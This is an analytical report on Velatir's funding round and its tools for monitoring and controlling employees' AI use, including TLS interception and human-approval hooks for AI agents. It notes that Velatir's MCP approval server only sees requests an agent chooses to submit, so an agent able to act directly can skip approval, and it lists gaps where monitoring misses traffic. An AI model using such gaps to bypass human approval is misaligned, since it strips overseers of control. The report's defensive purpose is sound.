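# Velatir's €5 million funding round and its tools for controlling AI use in European companies

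## The August 2026 round and what Velatir sells

Velatir, a software company from Odense in Denmark, sells software that lets companies see which artificial intelligence (AI) tools their employees use and what information goes into them, and stop or review uses that break company rules. On 20 August 2026 it announced €5 million in seed (early-stage) funding. Two venture capital firms, Spintop Ventures and Ugly Duckling Ventures, led the round together, according to The Next Web's *Velatir raises €5m to sell European companies control over their own AI*. Spintop, a Nordic early-stage firm, was a new investor, while Ugly Duckling, a Danish fund, had already led Velatir's smaller "pre-seed" round in February. Norrsken Evolve, another pre-seed investor, took part again. Jan Oberhauser, who founded and runs the workflow automation software company n8n, and Thomas Visti, a former robotics executive,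 invested as individuals. EIFO, Denmark's state export and investment fund, contributed a loan.

Accounts of Visti's career differ. Velatir's announcement calls him a former chief executive of both Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots. FinTech Global's *Velatir raises €5m to scale AI infrastructure in Europe*, which relies on a report by Sifted, also calls him a former chief executive of Universal Robots. The Next Web corrects the company, saying that Visti was chief commercial officer at Universal Robots and became a chief executive only later, at Mobile Industrial Robots. The correction is probably right, since The Next Web had seen the company's wording and deliberately changed it.

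### How the state loan works

EIFO contributed a match loan, which is for young companies that have already found a private investor. For every krone the investor puts in, EIFO lends up to one krone and takes no shares in return, according to *Match Loan*, its web page for applicants. The Danish business ministry, Erhvervsministeriet, explains in its fact sheet *“Match”-lån skal puste mere kapital i danske iværksættere* (2025) that innovative companies struggle to raise all their money on market terms at the start, and that a state lender can share the risk with private investors. The ministry widened the scheme that year and made it permanent.

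Reports of the round give neither the size nor the terms of Velatir's loan, so the standard terms are the best available guide. Under EIFO's *Match Loan* (2026), a loan runs from DKK 500,000 to DKK 3 million, or up to DKK 5 million in special cases. At the exchange rate The Next Web used for the pre-seed round, the two upper limits are about €0.4 million and a little under €0.7 million. Even the largest loan would equal only about 13 per cent of a €5 million round, so it could not match the round krone for krone.

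The interest rate is 5 per cent plus CIBOR3, a three-month reference rate for lending between banks in Copenhagen. For the first three years the borrower pays nothing, and EIFO adds the interest to the debt every quarter. The borrower then repays the loan in quarterly instalments over the next three years. If CIBOR3 stayed at 2 per cent, a loan of DKK 3 million would grow to about DKK 3.7 million before the first instalment. EIFO also collects an "exit bonus" of 5 per cent of the increase in the company's value, up to the amount of the original loan. For a DKK 3 million loan, the bonus would reach that cap if the company's value rose by DKK 60 million.

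In its presentation of the scheme, EIFO (2025) tells founders that the scheme requires no security and that they carry no personal liability, but the terms it presents include a first-ranking floating charge, which is a claim over all the company's present and future assets up to the nominal amount of the loan. Presumably the promise about security refers to the founders' own property. The charge also means that if Velatir became insolvent, EIFO would generally have a better claim on its assets than a customer who had prepaid for a year's subscription.

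It is unclear whether the loan is part of the €5 million or comes on top of it. The Next Web writes that EIFO "added" a match loan, which could mean extra money. Tech.eu's *Velatir secures €5M seed funding to expand its AI infrastructure across Europe* says EIFO "participated" in the round through the loan, which could mean the loan is part of the €5 million. The entry in Tech.eu's funding database, *Velatir* (2026), lists EIFO among six investors in a €5.0 million round but does not show whether that total includes the loan. The Hub's *Velatir*, a company profile on a jobs site for start-ups, puts the money raised so far at €6.3 million. That is roughly the sum of the two rounds, which is consistent with a loan inside the €5 million or one that Velatir left out of the count. Under the standard terms, the difference is small. Velatir either raised at least €4.3 million from investors and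 borrowed the rest, or raised €5 million from them and has up to €5.7 million in total.

### Two rounds in six months

Reports also differ on the size of the February round. *Danish startup Velatir raises €1.2M to build trust-based European AI infrastructure* (Laoun, 2026) puts it at €1.2 million, led by Ugly Duckling Ventures, with Norrsken Evolve as co-investor and support from the European Investment Fund, an EU body that finances small companies and the funds that invest in them. The Next Web gives DKK 10 million, or roughly €1.35 million. The krone figure looks like the original, and the lower sum may leave out part of the round, since €1.2 million is only about DKK 9 million.

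The seed round was 3.7 times as large as the pre-seed by The Next Web's figure and 4.2 times as large by Laoun's. If the €5 million includes a loan of the largest permitted size, investors still put in about 3.2 times as much as they had six months earlier, using the krone figure for the pre-seed.

Velatir says that sales had grown so fast since its launch that the seed round came together in two weeks. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. EIFO takes about a month to process a match loan after a start-up finds its investor, and it pays out only when the investors do. The two weeks therefore probably cover only the investors' decision to commit. Two of the three funds also knew Velatir from February, which would have shortened their checks. The company has published no valuation, revenue or customer numbers, although Arab Founders' *Denmark-Based Startup Velatir Raises €5M to Expand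 Enterprise AI Governance Platform* reports 80 customers without giving a source.

The loan terms give an indirect indication of Velatir's revenue. EIFO's web page and its Danish terms sheet, *Matchlån*, limit the scheme to companies with less than DKK 3 million in lifetime revenue. (The English sheet from January 2026 has DKK 30 million, most likely a misprint.) If EIFO applied the lower limit, Velatir's revenue up to its latest published accounts came to less than about €0.4 million. Those accounts would not yet include sales made in 2026, so the limit neither supports nor contradicts the company's report of fast growth since launch.

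### The founders and the founding year

The Next Web describes the backgrounds of Velatir's four founders. Michael Blicher Sørensen, the chief executive, led security audits across Meta's data centres and before that spent years on electronic warfare in the Danish Defence. Christian Møller, the chief operating officer, trained as a lawyer and led a large European financial group's compliance with the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, and DORA, an EU law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems. Elias Sørensen, the chief technology officer, has a patent on controlling vehicles with AI. Andreas Paulli, the chief product officer, came from the software company Usercentrics, where he rebuilt the administrators' dashboard of Cookiebot, a tool for managing cookie consent on websites.

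Sørensen and Møller have done the same kind of work as Velatir's buyers, in security audit and regulatory compliance. Paulli's experience is also relevant to the product, since Cookiebot is compliance software that a customer's own administrators have to operate. The Next Web does not name Møller's former employer, so a bank or insurer that values this experience may want to ask which group it was and what the job involved.

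Sources disagree on when Velatir was founded. Laoun gave the year as 2023, The Hub lists 2025, and Vestbee's *Danish AI startup Velatir raises €5M to accelerate European expansion* (2026) gives 2026. The 2026 date is wrong, because the founders launched a product under the Velatir name on 28 May 2025, according to Product Hunt's *Velatir* (2025). The published accounts don't settle whether 2023 or 2025 is right, but the founders may have begun work in 2023 and registered the company in 2025. A buyer can look up the registration date in the Danish company register under Velatir ApS, the legal name on the company's Firefox add-on store listing.

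### From approving AI actions to overseeing all AI use

The current product gathers records of a company's AI use in one place and checks them against rules. Each record, which Velatir calls a trace, covers one interaction with an AI service, such as an employee's prompt or the response to it. Traces come from a browser extension, from code that customers build into their own software, and from connectors to other systems, including Oberhauser's n8n. According to Velatir's documentation, automated "agents" then assess every trace at the same time, each for a different concern, such as data protection, access control or human resources rules. Based on their assessments, the platform allows the interaction, blocks it or passes it to a person, who can respond in Slack, Teams, email or a web dashboard. It logs each step for later audits. Customers also get a directory of more than 4,000 AI tools.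 Velatir says everything runs on European-owned infrastructure.

Velatir started with a much narrower product, a small software kit for developers that paused an AI system before it acted and asked a person for approval. When the company offered it in May 2025, one of the founders wrote on Product Hunt that AI models still made "small, costly mistakes", especially in unusual cases, and that this was not good enough for regulated work. The founder said the alternatives were to improve the model, which was slow and expensive, or to review its decisions afterwards in a way that did not suit how teams work. *Building in Public*, an undated Velatir post apparently from the same spring, describes the team adding review channels beyond email and Slack and testing a system for scoring risk. It also announces that the company had joined Microsoft's start-up programme, which gave it access to the Azure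 cloud. This is hard to square with Velatir's later claim to have used European infrastructure from the beginning.

Human approval was still Velatir's main selling point when the pre-seed round closed. In February 2026 Laoun described infrastructure "that adds human review to AI actions", though the platform by then also mapped AI use across an organisation. Velatir's *About Us* page gives its mission as helping businesses bring human judgment into AI systems. On its home page, Velatir lists the tracking of AI services before approval, but still invites visitors to set up their first approval in under 30 seconds. The August coverage barely mentions approval. Vestbee describes real-time visibility into AI use, data flows and costs, with controls over employees, devices, suppliers and AI agents (systems that take actions themselves, such as sending an email or changing a file).

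The latest descriptions of Velatir's product also promise to help companies get more out of AI. According to FinTech Global, Velatir believes companies have a "permission problem" with AI more than a technology problem, because trial projects stall when nobody owns them or can approve the next step. Besides oversight, the company now offers guidance to turn occasional users into capable ones. Its profile on The Hub goes further and calls the product an "AI enablement layer". Spintop Ventures, the new lead investor, still describes the product on its portfolio page, *Velatir*, as a way to build human oversight into AI workflows, though.

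The change is substantial because the two functions cover different kinds of AI use. An approval step covers only the actions that a developer has chosen to route through it when building an AI system. It cannot detect an accountant pasting a spreadsheet into a chatbot in a browser tab. To detect that, Velatir needs software in the employee's browser or on the device, and it has to record what people do as well as what programs do. The potential market for monitoring is far bigger, since any company with office staff might want such a record, but the employer also takes on the problems of workplace monitoring. The approval function has been on sale longer, since May 2025, so a buyer who mainly wants monitoring should test that part separately.

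### Shadow AI

The demand for this kind of monitoring comes from shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use at work without their employer's approval or knowledge. Most of this use is for ordinary work under deadline, when the approved systems are secure but slow and the outside tools are fast. freeCodeCamp's *Shadow AI Explained* describes a software engineer who pastes internal code into an AI model to understand an error, and a sales executive who uploads customer notes to improve a pitch. Neither has to install anything or ask the IT department, so the company doesn't find out in the ways it usually learns about new software. The code or customer notes have then gone to a supplier with which the employer may have no contract.

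Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on the question asked. Velatir's *Why Your Browser Holds the Key to AI Discovery* cites an IBM study in which 80 per cent of American office workers used AI in their jobs and only 22 per cent relied exclusively on tools from their employer. Velatir concludes that the rest use AI services in the browser, often through personal accounts. The two percentages do not establish this, because someone who does not rely exclusively on the employer's tools may still use them for most tasks, and may have permission to use other tools for the rest.

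*Shadow AI Doesn't Need a New App. It Just Needs Your Browser* (Yang, 2026) reports a company survey in which 54.6 per cent of knowledge workers said they were "definitely or possibly" using AI tools their employer had not approved. Yang writes for Neon Cyber, which sells browser security software. Because the figure includes "possibly", it takes in people who do not know their employer's policy. Yang also cites IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches, in which 20 per cent of organisations had identified unauthorised AI tools on their systems. Both figures can be true, because the first counts workers who report possible use while the second counts organisations that have found such tools, and those that never looked will have found none.

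Velatir and Neon Cyber profit when employers worry about shadow AI, and the IBM survey covered American office workers. The figures make it likely that unapproved use is widespread, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is in a particular European company or how often the material staff paste in is confidential.

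## Finding and recording the AI tools that staff use

Velatir collects traces of AI use through several pieces of software, each covering a different part of what employees do. Most companies would start with the browser extension, which Velatir recommends as the fastest first source because it requires no code changes. They would then add a scan that looks for AI applications on company computers and a desktop client that reads the traffic of AI programs outside the browser. Connecting software that the company builds itself is best left until last because it takes a developer's time. Almost everything known about how these tools work comes from Velatir's own documentation, and no outside laboratory seems to have published a test of them.

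### The browser extension

Suppose an accountant pastes a list of customers into ChatGPT and asks for a summary. When the page loaded, Velatir's browser extension added a monitoring script to it. According to Velatir, this script captures the prompt when the accountant presses a key or clicks to submit it. The extension filters the text locally and then sends it to Velatir's server, where Velatir agents compare it with the company's rules. Depending on the result, the extension lets the prompt through, blocks it or flags it. It also inspects ChatGPT's reply as it arrives.

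On its Chrome Web Store page, Velatir promises to evaluate every prompt "before it's sent", meaning before it goes to the AI service. According to Velatir's description of a trace's life cycle, its server stores each new trace with the status "Received" before assessing it. Blocking a prompt that contains a customer list therefore keeps the list from ChatGPT, but Velatir has already received it.

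The local filter may reduce what Velatir receives. Velatir lists automatic redaction of personal data and a search for patterns such as passwords and API keys (codes that programs use to log in to a service). It gives no accuracy figures and does not make clear whether the redaction always happens before the text leaves the browser. A buyer can test this by submitting invented customer records and looking at the trace. Customers who don't want Velatir to receive the text at all can ask about hosting the server themselves, which Velatir mentions in its browser store listings but hardly describes.

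The extension needs broad access to do this work. According to its Firefox add-on page, it requires access to browser tabs and to the user's data on all websites, and Velatir declares that it collects browsing activity and website content. The browser lets the extension read any page, including webmail or an online bank, so the customer relies on Velatir's code to limit it to AI services. A security team should check what the extension sends while someone visits ordinary websites, and check again after larger updates.

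A company's IT department normally installs the extension for everyone. Velatir's *Browser extension MSI* describes a Windows package that forces the installation in Chrome, Edge and Firefox and enters the company's access token, so employees have nothing to set up. Other browsers need separate configuration. An optional helper program can look up the signed-in user in the company directory and add their department, office and group membership to every trace. The company can then apply different rules to, say, human resources and engineering. According to Velatir's *Directory context*, the helper never reads email addresses, telephone numbers or photographs, and it replaces group names with coded keys. In a small office, however, a department and a location may be enough to identify one person.

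### Finding installed applications

The extension cannot detect programs outside the browser. To find those, Velatir supplies a script that the IT department runs on each computer, usually once a day, through its existing device management system. The script downloads a list of AI tools and looks for signs of each one by checking running programs, known file locations, Windows registry entries, add-ons for code editors on Macs and Linux machines, and Docker images (packaged software that developers run in isolation). Velatir's *Local detection* includes the full code, so customers can see what the script checks.

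It then sends Velatir the machine's identifier, name and operating system, and a list of the tools it found. It sends no prompts or answers. A finding shows that a tool was present, and sometimes that it was running during the scan. It doesn't show who used the tool or for what, and it reveals little about how often the tool was used.

The instructions for Macs and Linux machines have a weakness because they store the customer's API key in a file that every account on the computer can read. Velatir's guide does not explain what someone with that key could do besides downloading the list and submitting findings, so a customer should ask before rolling out the script and use a separate key for it if possible.

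Velatir's Explorer Agent matches the findings from the scan and the extension against the company's catalogue of more than 4,000 AI services. An administrator can see each service's category, how Velatir detected the service, how much the organisation uses it and whether it operates within EU infrastructure, according to Velatir's *Service Catalogue*. The administrator can filter for services in use to get a first list of the organisation's shadow AI.

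The size of Velatir's catalogue is a poor guide to how much it can record. The Chrome listing, last updated on 22 June 2026, gives 4,000 platforms near the top and "200+ AI services" further down. The lower figure is probably left over from an earlier version, since the documentation gives the higher one, as does the Firefox listing from August in both places. The extension needs only a website's address to recognise it, but capturing a prompt is harder because the extension has to work with the way that site sends text, which the site's owner can change at any time. Velatir claims to monitor prompts and responses on all 4,000 platforms and names 33 of them. A company should test the extension on the ten or twenty services its staff use most.

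### How TLS interception works

The desktop client records what people type into AI programs outside the browser. It currently covers the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, Microsoft Copilot (both in the Office programs and as a separate application), Claude's desktop application, and the Claude and ChatGPT add-ins for Word. Velatir says the client captures the prompt, the model, the response, the number of tokens (the units of text that AI companies count) and details of the program and user for each interaction.

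These programs encrypt their traffic, so the client has to decrypt it first. They use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the same encryption that protects "https" web addresses. When a program connects to a server, the server presents a certificate, which links the server's name to an encryption key and is signed by a certificate authority. The program accepts the certificate if the signature leads back to a root certificate on the device's list of trusted authorities. The program and server then agree on secret keys for the connection. Anyone between them can usually see which server the laptop is connected to, but not what it sends.

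TLS interception splits this connection in two. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, sits between the application and the server and holds a separate encrypted connection with each. It has to look like the real server to the application. mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, part of the manual for a widely used interception tool, describes one way to do this. The proxy pauses the application's connection, connects to the real server, reads the names in its certificate and creates a new certificate with the same names, signed by the proxy's own certificate authority. Velatir's proxy also creates certificates for individual servers as it needs them. An application would normally reject such a certificate, but it accepts Velatir's because the installer has put Velatir's root certificate on the device's trusted list.

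### One request from a coding assistant

When a developer asks Claude Code to repair a function, the request first goes to Velatir's proxy, which runs on the developer's own computer. On a Mac, an extension built on Apple's official interface for such proxies redirects outgoing connections to the proxy. On Windows, the client adds a virtual network adapter and routes outgoing web traffic through it. It also blocks QUIC, a newer, faster protocol for encrypted web traffic, so that programs fall back on an older one the proxy can read. Installation requires administrator rights on both systems. macOS also requires approval of the extension, which an IT department can give in advance for company Macs.

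Velatir writes that the proxy then checks the server's name, the program that opened the connection and the request path (the part of a web address after the server's name) against a list of known AI applications. The proxy reads the server's name from the connection's opening message. If all three match, it decrypts the connection. Otherwise, it passes the traffic on unread.

This description cannot be entirely accurate. The proxy can see the program and the server's name without decrypting a request, but it has to decrypt the request to read the path. Most likely it uses the program and server name to decide whether to decrypt a request, then uses the path to decide whether to record it. If so, some requests from a supported application are decrypted on the laptop even though Velatir never receives them. The difference is small for most companies, but a data protection officer who has to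 describe the processing should get a precise answer.

After decrypting the developer's request, the proxy forwards it to Anthropic over a new encrypted connection and sends a trace to Velatir. According to Velatir's *Download and install*, the trace should appear on the dashboard within a few seconds. If a Velatir agent is authorized to block and does so, the client replaces the response with a 403, the standard web code for a refused request, before it reaches the application.

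The desktop client may act too late to protect the prompt. Its trace includes the response and the response's token count, which exist only after the AI service has answered. If the client waits for them before asking for a decision, any source code in the prompt has already left the company, and a block only stops the developer from seeing the answer. Velatir does not say whether the client can also hold back the prompt. The browser extension captures the text at submission and can stop it there. A company that wants the desktop client for data loss prevention (stopping sensitive data from leaving) should have Velatir demonstrate a blocked prompt and check on a test network that nothing reaches the AI service.

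A separate supervisor program checks every 30 seconds that the proxy is running and restarts it if necessary. If the proxy has crashed while traffic still depends on it, the supervisor removes the redirection so that the computer stays online. AI use can then go unrecorded for a short time, which most employers will prefer to cutting off everyone's internet access. According to Velatir, the client saves traces when a computer cannot reach the company, but no agent can assess them until the connection returns.

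The supervisor also checks for updates every four hours and installs them automatically. Security fixes arrive quickly as a result, but an attacker who took over Velatir's update system could also put harmful software on customers' computers within hours. On Windows, the supervisor starts with the highest rights available to the user. Larger customers can ask for their own update channel and try each version on a few machines first.

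Velatir says the client does not read files, browser history or the clipboard, does not record screenshots or keystrokes, and does not need the camera or full disk access. Employees see only a small icon in the system tray, so they do not learn from the software itself that their employer can read their prompts.

### The security risks of interception

Normally the application checks the server's certificate, but when a proxy intercepts the connection, only the proxy can do this. If it does so badly, an attacker may be able to pose as the AI service without anyone noticing. Two academic studies found serious faults in earlier interception products. *Killed by Proxy* (2016), by Xavier de Carné de Carnavalet and Mohammad Mannan, analysed 14 antivirus and parental-control products for Windows. Four of them allowed an attacker on the network to impersonate servers under the default settings,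 and two more did so when the user switched on TLS filtering. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), by Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, measured interception on Firefox's update servers, several shopping sites and Cloudflare's network. It also tested popular products and found that nearly all made connections less secure.

Both studies predate Velatir and the current version of TLS, which came out in 2018, so their failure rates are no guide to a recently written product. They do show that a tester should check whether the proxy rejects expired certificates, certificates for the wrong server and certificates from an unknown authority. Public websites with deliberately faulty certificates won't work for this, because Velatir's client passes on their traffic without reading it, so the tester has to imitate a supported AI service on a closed network.

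Velatir decrypts only connections to listed AI applications, so a fault in its certificate check should affect only those connections. Cloudflare's *Enable TLS decryption* describes a broader approach, in which a gateway decrypts all of a company's HTTPS traffic, including staff's online banking.

The limit does not help if someone steals the key that signs the proxy's certificates. A device that trusts a root certificate generally trusts it for every website, so a thief could use the key to imitate a bank or the company's own login page. Velatir publishes one root certificate for its customers alongside the installer, and the proxy must have a signing key on the laptop because it signs certificates there. Velatir doesn't explain in its installation guides whether each device gets its own key. If all devices shared one, a thief who extracted it from a single laptop could attack every customer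 that uses the default certificate. In 2014 and early 2015, Lenovo sold laptops with Superfish, an advertising program that intercepted TLS using the same private key on every machine. Whether Velatir's devices share a key is probably the most important technical question for a buyer of the desktop client.

A customer can avoid depending on Velatir's certificate by supplying its own. Velatir's *Bring your own CA* recommends this for companies that already run a certificate authority (CA). The company then has to copy the CA's private key, and the password that protects it, to every laptop. Velatir also asks for a certificate whose subject and issuer match, which normally means a root certificate. A company that used its main internal root would be putting one of its most sensitive keys on hundreds of laptops.

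Creating a new certificate authority for this purpose alone would be safer. The IT department would then have to add another root certificate to every device, which loses some of the convenience Velatir advertises. But it could withdraw that certificate after a theft without disrupting anything else. For a short trial on a few test machines, Velatir's default certificate is simpler.

Some companies don't need to take these risks. Velatir writes that the extension is enough if staff use AI only in the browser. The scan of installed applications can show whether they do. Because the scan decrypts nothing, it makes sense to run it for a few weeks before deciding on the desktop client.

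### Connections to a company's own software

The extension and the desktop client monitor people's use of other companies' products. When a business builds its own AI system, such as one that answers customers by email, its developers can connect it directly to Velatir. Velatir offers software kits for the programming languages Python and TypeScript, a component for the workflow tool n8n, and a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. It also lists a general programming interface and a connection to LangChain, a framework for building AI applications.

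With the Python kit, a developer marks a function such as "send email". Each time the AI system calls it, the kit sends Velatir the function's name and inputs, including the recipient and the message text. If Velatir approves, the function runs. If a person has to decide, the kit checks for an answer every five seconds, and a refusal stops the function from running, as Velatir explains on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Velatir's *TypeScript SDK* works in the same way. Unmarked functions run as before, and the kit sends Velatir nothing about them.

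PyPI's record also shows that version 1.0.4 came from a private code repository called "velatir-demo" under the username eliassorensen, presumably Velatir's chief technology officer. Young companies often work this way, but a bank's security team would probably want the code in an account that Velatir controls.

The n8n component pauses an automated workflow, such as paying an invoice, until someone approves it, declines it or asks for a change. Velatir's *n8n Community Node* gives a default time limit of ten minutes. An approver in a meeting could miss that, so customers should raise the limit and test what the workflow does when time runs out. n8n's *Integrate Velatir with 1000+ apps and services* states that Velatir built the component and n8n has verified it. The verification provides some outside assurance, although n8n's founder has since invested in Velatir.

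The MCP server gives an AI agent a tool for requesting human approval. Velatir's *What is MCP?* calls this approval mandatory, but the server receives only the requests that the agent submits and never carries out the action itself. If the agent can also send email directly, the server can't stop it from doing so without asking. The Python kit gives firmer control because the check is part of the function that performs the action. For actions with serious consequences, developers should therefore put the check in that function rather than rely on the agent to follow instructions.

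### Gaps in coverage

Velatir tells customers that it captures every AI interaction across the organisation, but its technical pages describe narrower coverage. The desktop client reads traffic from only a short list of applications and passes everything else on unread. According to Velatir, the client also lets through traffic from programs that accept only a certificate chosen by their maker. In these cases the employee's work continues normally and the activity does not appear on the dashboard.

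Other programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and may stop working until an administrator adds the proxy's certificate to it. Velatir names Node.js, Python and Java, which many developers use, so a software company can expect more support requests than a law firm. Other security products that capture traffic at the same level can also cause conflicts. On Windows, the client has to restart if a VPN, an encrypted connection to the company network, switches on or off while the client is running. Velatir promises in *VPN compatibility* to remove this limitation in a future version. The desktop client does not yet run on Linux, although the scan for installed applications does.

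The largest gap in coverage is probably devices that the employer does not manage. Velatir's software can record activity only on computers where it is installed, and an employer usually cannot install it on an employee's own phone or home computer. Shadow AI often involves personal accounts, so some of it is likely to happen on personal devices too. A dashboard that shows little use of unapproved tools is therefore weak evidence that staff have stopped using them, especially just after the employer has started blocking them. An anonymous staff survey would give a rough idea of what the software misses.

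Velatir's *Enterprise deployment* advises customers to try the desktop client for two weeks with 10 to 50 people who together cover the AI tools in common use. During the trial, a customer can measure coverage by having each participant send a few agreed test prompts from every tool they normally use. The IT department then counts how many prompts appear as traces and how many the software correctly blocks. The test is worth repeating every few months because an update to an AI tool can stop the recording without any visible fault.

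## Deciding what to allow, block or send to a person

When a trace reaches Velatir's server, two agents check it. Data Protection looks for sensitive information in the text, and Gatekeeper checks whether the company permits the AI service. They work independently, so a patient's diagnosis pasted into an approved chatbot passes Gatekeeper's check but fails Data Protection's.

Velatir is inconsistent about how many agents it offers. Velatir's *What Are Agents?*, as it stood in April 2026, covers only two, for data protection and access control. Its introduction to the platform also lists checks for human resources compliance, brand safety and business risk, which would make five. A company that wants checks beyond data protection and access control should ask to see the relevant agent working.

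### What the two agents check

In May 2026, Data Protection covered five categories of sensitive data, according to Velatir's *What Is the Data Protection Agent?*: personal information (passport numbers, or names with contact details), financial data (card numbers, salaries), credentials (passwords, API keys), health information (diagnoses, prescriptions) and intellectual property (the company's own code, trade secrets). Customers could switch individual rules on or off.

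By June Velatir had renamed the agent Data Protector and made it a paid add-on. Velatir's *Data Protector* lists health information, beliefs and biometric details under personal data, and intellectual property is no longer a category. Customers can instead write their own instructions, for example to block every prompt that contains a project's codename. Velatir still advertises on the Chrome Web Store that it can block source code. A software company should check whether the current agent recognises code without special instructions.

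Some of these categories are much harder to detect than others. Software can recognise a card number fairly reliably because it has a standard length and a check digit. Trade secrets have no standard form, so automated checks have to rely on less reliable clues, such as the wording or a label like "restricted".

Gatekeeper works from lists of approved and blocked services. The rules can differ between workspaces, which are divisions of a customer's account, so a company might allow a service for marketing staff but block it for finance staff. When someone opens a service the company has not yet assessed, Gatekeeper can hold the trace until a person decides, according to Velatir's *What Is the Gatekeeper Agent?*. Velatir's product page, *Gatekeeper*, adds that customers can filter services by country of origin, data location, certification and type. Employees who open a restricted service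 see a message, and their requests for access can go to a reviewer.

Gatekeeper's task is easier because it only has to identify the service and look up its status. Its mistakes will mostly come from outdated information, for instance when a supplier moves its data to another country. Data Protection has to interpret free text, so it will make some mistakes however carefully the customer sets it up.

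### Roles and verdicts

Each agent gives a trace one of three verdicts, which Velatir calls intents. "Allow" means the trace complies with the rules, "block" means it should stop, and "escalate" means the team should know about it. The effect of each verdict depends on the agent's role. The table shows these effects as listed in Velatir's *Roles and Intents* in May 2026.

| Role | Verdict: allow | Verdict: block | Verdict: escalate |
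|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Log | Log | Log |
| Enforcer | Log | Block | Notify connected channels |

An Observer never interrupts anyone. If it finds a password in a prompt, the prompt still goes to the AI service, and the finding appears only in the dashboard. An Enforcer can stop the prompt or send a notification through a channel such as Slack.

The Chrome listing includes another response that Velatir's table omits, a warning that tells employees why the software flagged their text. A warning would be useful in doubtful cases, since the person typing usually knows whether a name belongs to a real customer or was invented for a training exercise.

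### The recommended rollout

Velatir advises customers to start every agent as an Observer and keep it there for at least one to two weeks. The customer then reviews what the agents would have blocked or escalated and switches off rules that produce too many false alarms. It can then make an agent an Enforcer wherever a leak would do more harm than an occasional interruption. According to Velatir's *Configuring Agents*, each workspace can follow the company-wide settings, use its own or switch an agent off. A hospital could enforce the rules for staff who handle patient records and only observe everyone else.

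The product's default setting contradicts this advice. Since June, each new Data Protector has started as an Enforcer, so it will block prompts from the first day unless the customer changes its role before activating it.

The findings list from the observation period contains only what the agents flagged, so the customer can use it to find false alarms but not sensitive prompts that the agents missed. Reading a random sample of the remaining prompts would be slow and intrusive, and it might turn up nothing because missed cases are rare. The customer would do better to invent a few dozen prompts, some sensitive and some harmless, in the languages and formats its staff use, then submit them and count the agents' mistakes.

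### How many alerts would be right

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, using illustrative figures that do not come from Velatir, that employees send 10,000 prompts a day and 1 per cent of them contain sensitive data. If the agent catches 90 per cent of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it will raise 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones a day.

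Of these prompts, 100 are then sensitive, and the agent catches 90 and misses 10. It also flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 harmless prompts, which adds 198 false alerts. Of the 288 alerts, 90 (about 31 per cent) are correct. The false alerts outnumber the correct ones because there are 99 harmless prompts for every sensitive one.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
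|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Agent flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, not 2% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Agent catches 99% of sensitive prompts, not 90% | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% of prompts are sensitive, not 1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Reducing false alarms is by far the most helpful change for the people who read the alerts. Catching more of the sensitive prompts prevents more leaks but barely changes the share of alerts that are correct. If each alert took two minutes to check, the original 288 would take 9.6 hours a day, more than one full-time job. At the lower false-alarm rate, the work would take a little over three hours.

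The same numbers can help a company choose between observing and enforcing. Blocking all 288 prompts would stop 90 leaks and interrupt harmless work 198 times, or 2.2 interruptions for each leak. Blocking is worthwhile if the average leak does more than 2.2 times as much harm as an interruption. Health records and passwords easily meet that test, but a customer's first name in a draft email may not. This calculation leaves out the risk that frequent interruptions will drive employees to use their own phones instead.

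### Tests of sensitive-data detectors

Velatir does not appear to have published accuracy figures for Data Protection, so a buyer cannot replace the assumed rates with real ones. An example in Velatir's *REST API Integration* shows an assessment with a confidence of 0.95, but that is the system's own estimate of its certainty about one request. It would be evidence of accuracy only if Velatir had shown that about 95 per cent of assessments with that score are correct.

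Published tests of other detectors give some idea of how well a detector can perform. They mostly report recall, the share of sensitive items that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. In the worked example, recall was 90 per cent and precision 31 per cent.

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared a detector for personal information they had built at Cisco with models from NVIDIA, Fastino and OpenAI. They set each detector's sensitivity using 100,000 real chatbot conversations, so that it wrongly flagged any given type of identifier in at most 0.1 per cent of them. They then measured the share of identifiers each detector found in two sets of artificial texts. On one set, the Cisco, NVIDIA and Fastino detectors all found at least 98 per cent of email addresses. Cisco's found 98 per cent of credit card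 numbers, NVIDIA's 69 per cent and Fastino's 57 per cent. For tax numbers, the shares were 85, 64 and 40 per cent.

The 0.1 per cent limit applied to each type of identifier separately. A product that looks for twelve types could wrongly flag up to 1.2 per cent of harmless prompts if the errors never overlapped. In the worked example, that would mean about 119 false alerts a day, and 43 per cent of alerts would be correct.

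Cisco's results also depended heavily on what counted as sensitive, so a supplier's accuracy figure means little without the definitions behind it. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the test texts under their own definitions, which require some sign of what a number is. The original labels often treated a bare string of characters as, say, a passport number. When they scored their detector against the original labels instead, its recall for tax numbers fell from 85 to 39 per cent, although the texts and the detector's output were the same.

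Detection also varied by language. For card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels covered, Cisco's detector found 99 per cent in German and all of them in Dutch, but only 65 per cent in Hindi. NVIDIA's found 62 per cent in German and 54 per cent in Dutch. The test covered eight languages but not Danish, so a Danish customer of Velatir should include CPR numbers (Danish personal identification numbers) among its invented prompts.

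ServiceNow, a business software company, tested five detectors on a much wider range of information in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). The test used 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal information. The table gives each detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and its recall for the most sensitive information, such as health, religion and criminal offences.

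| Detector | F1 | Recall for the most sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (mostly patterns and rules) | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

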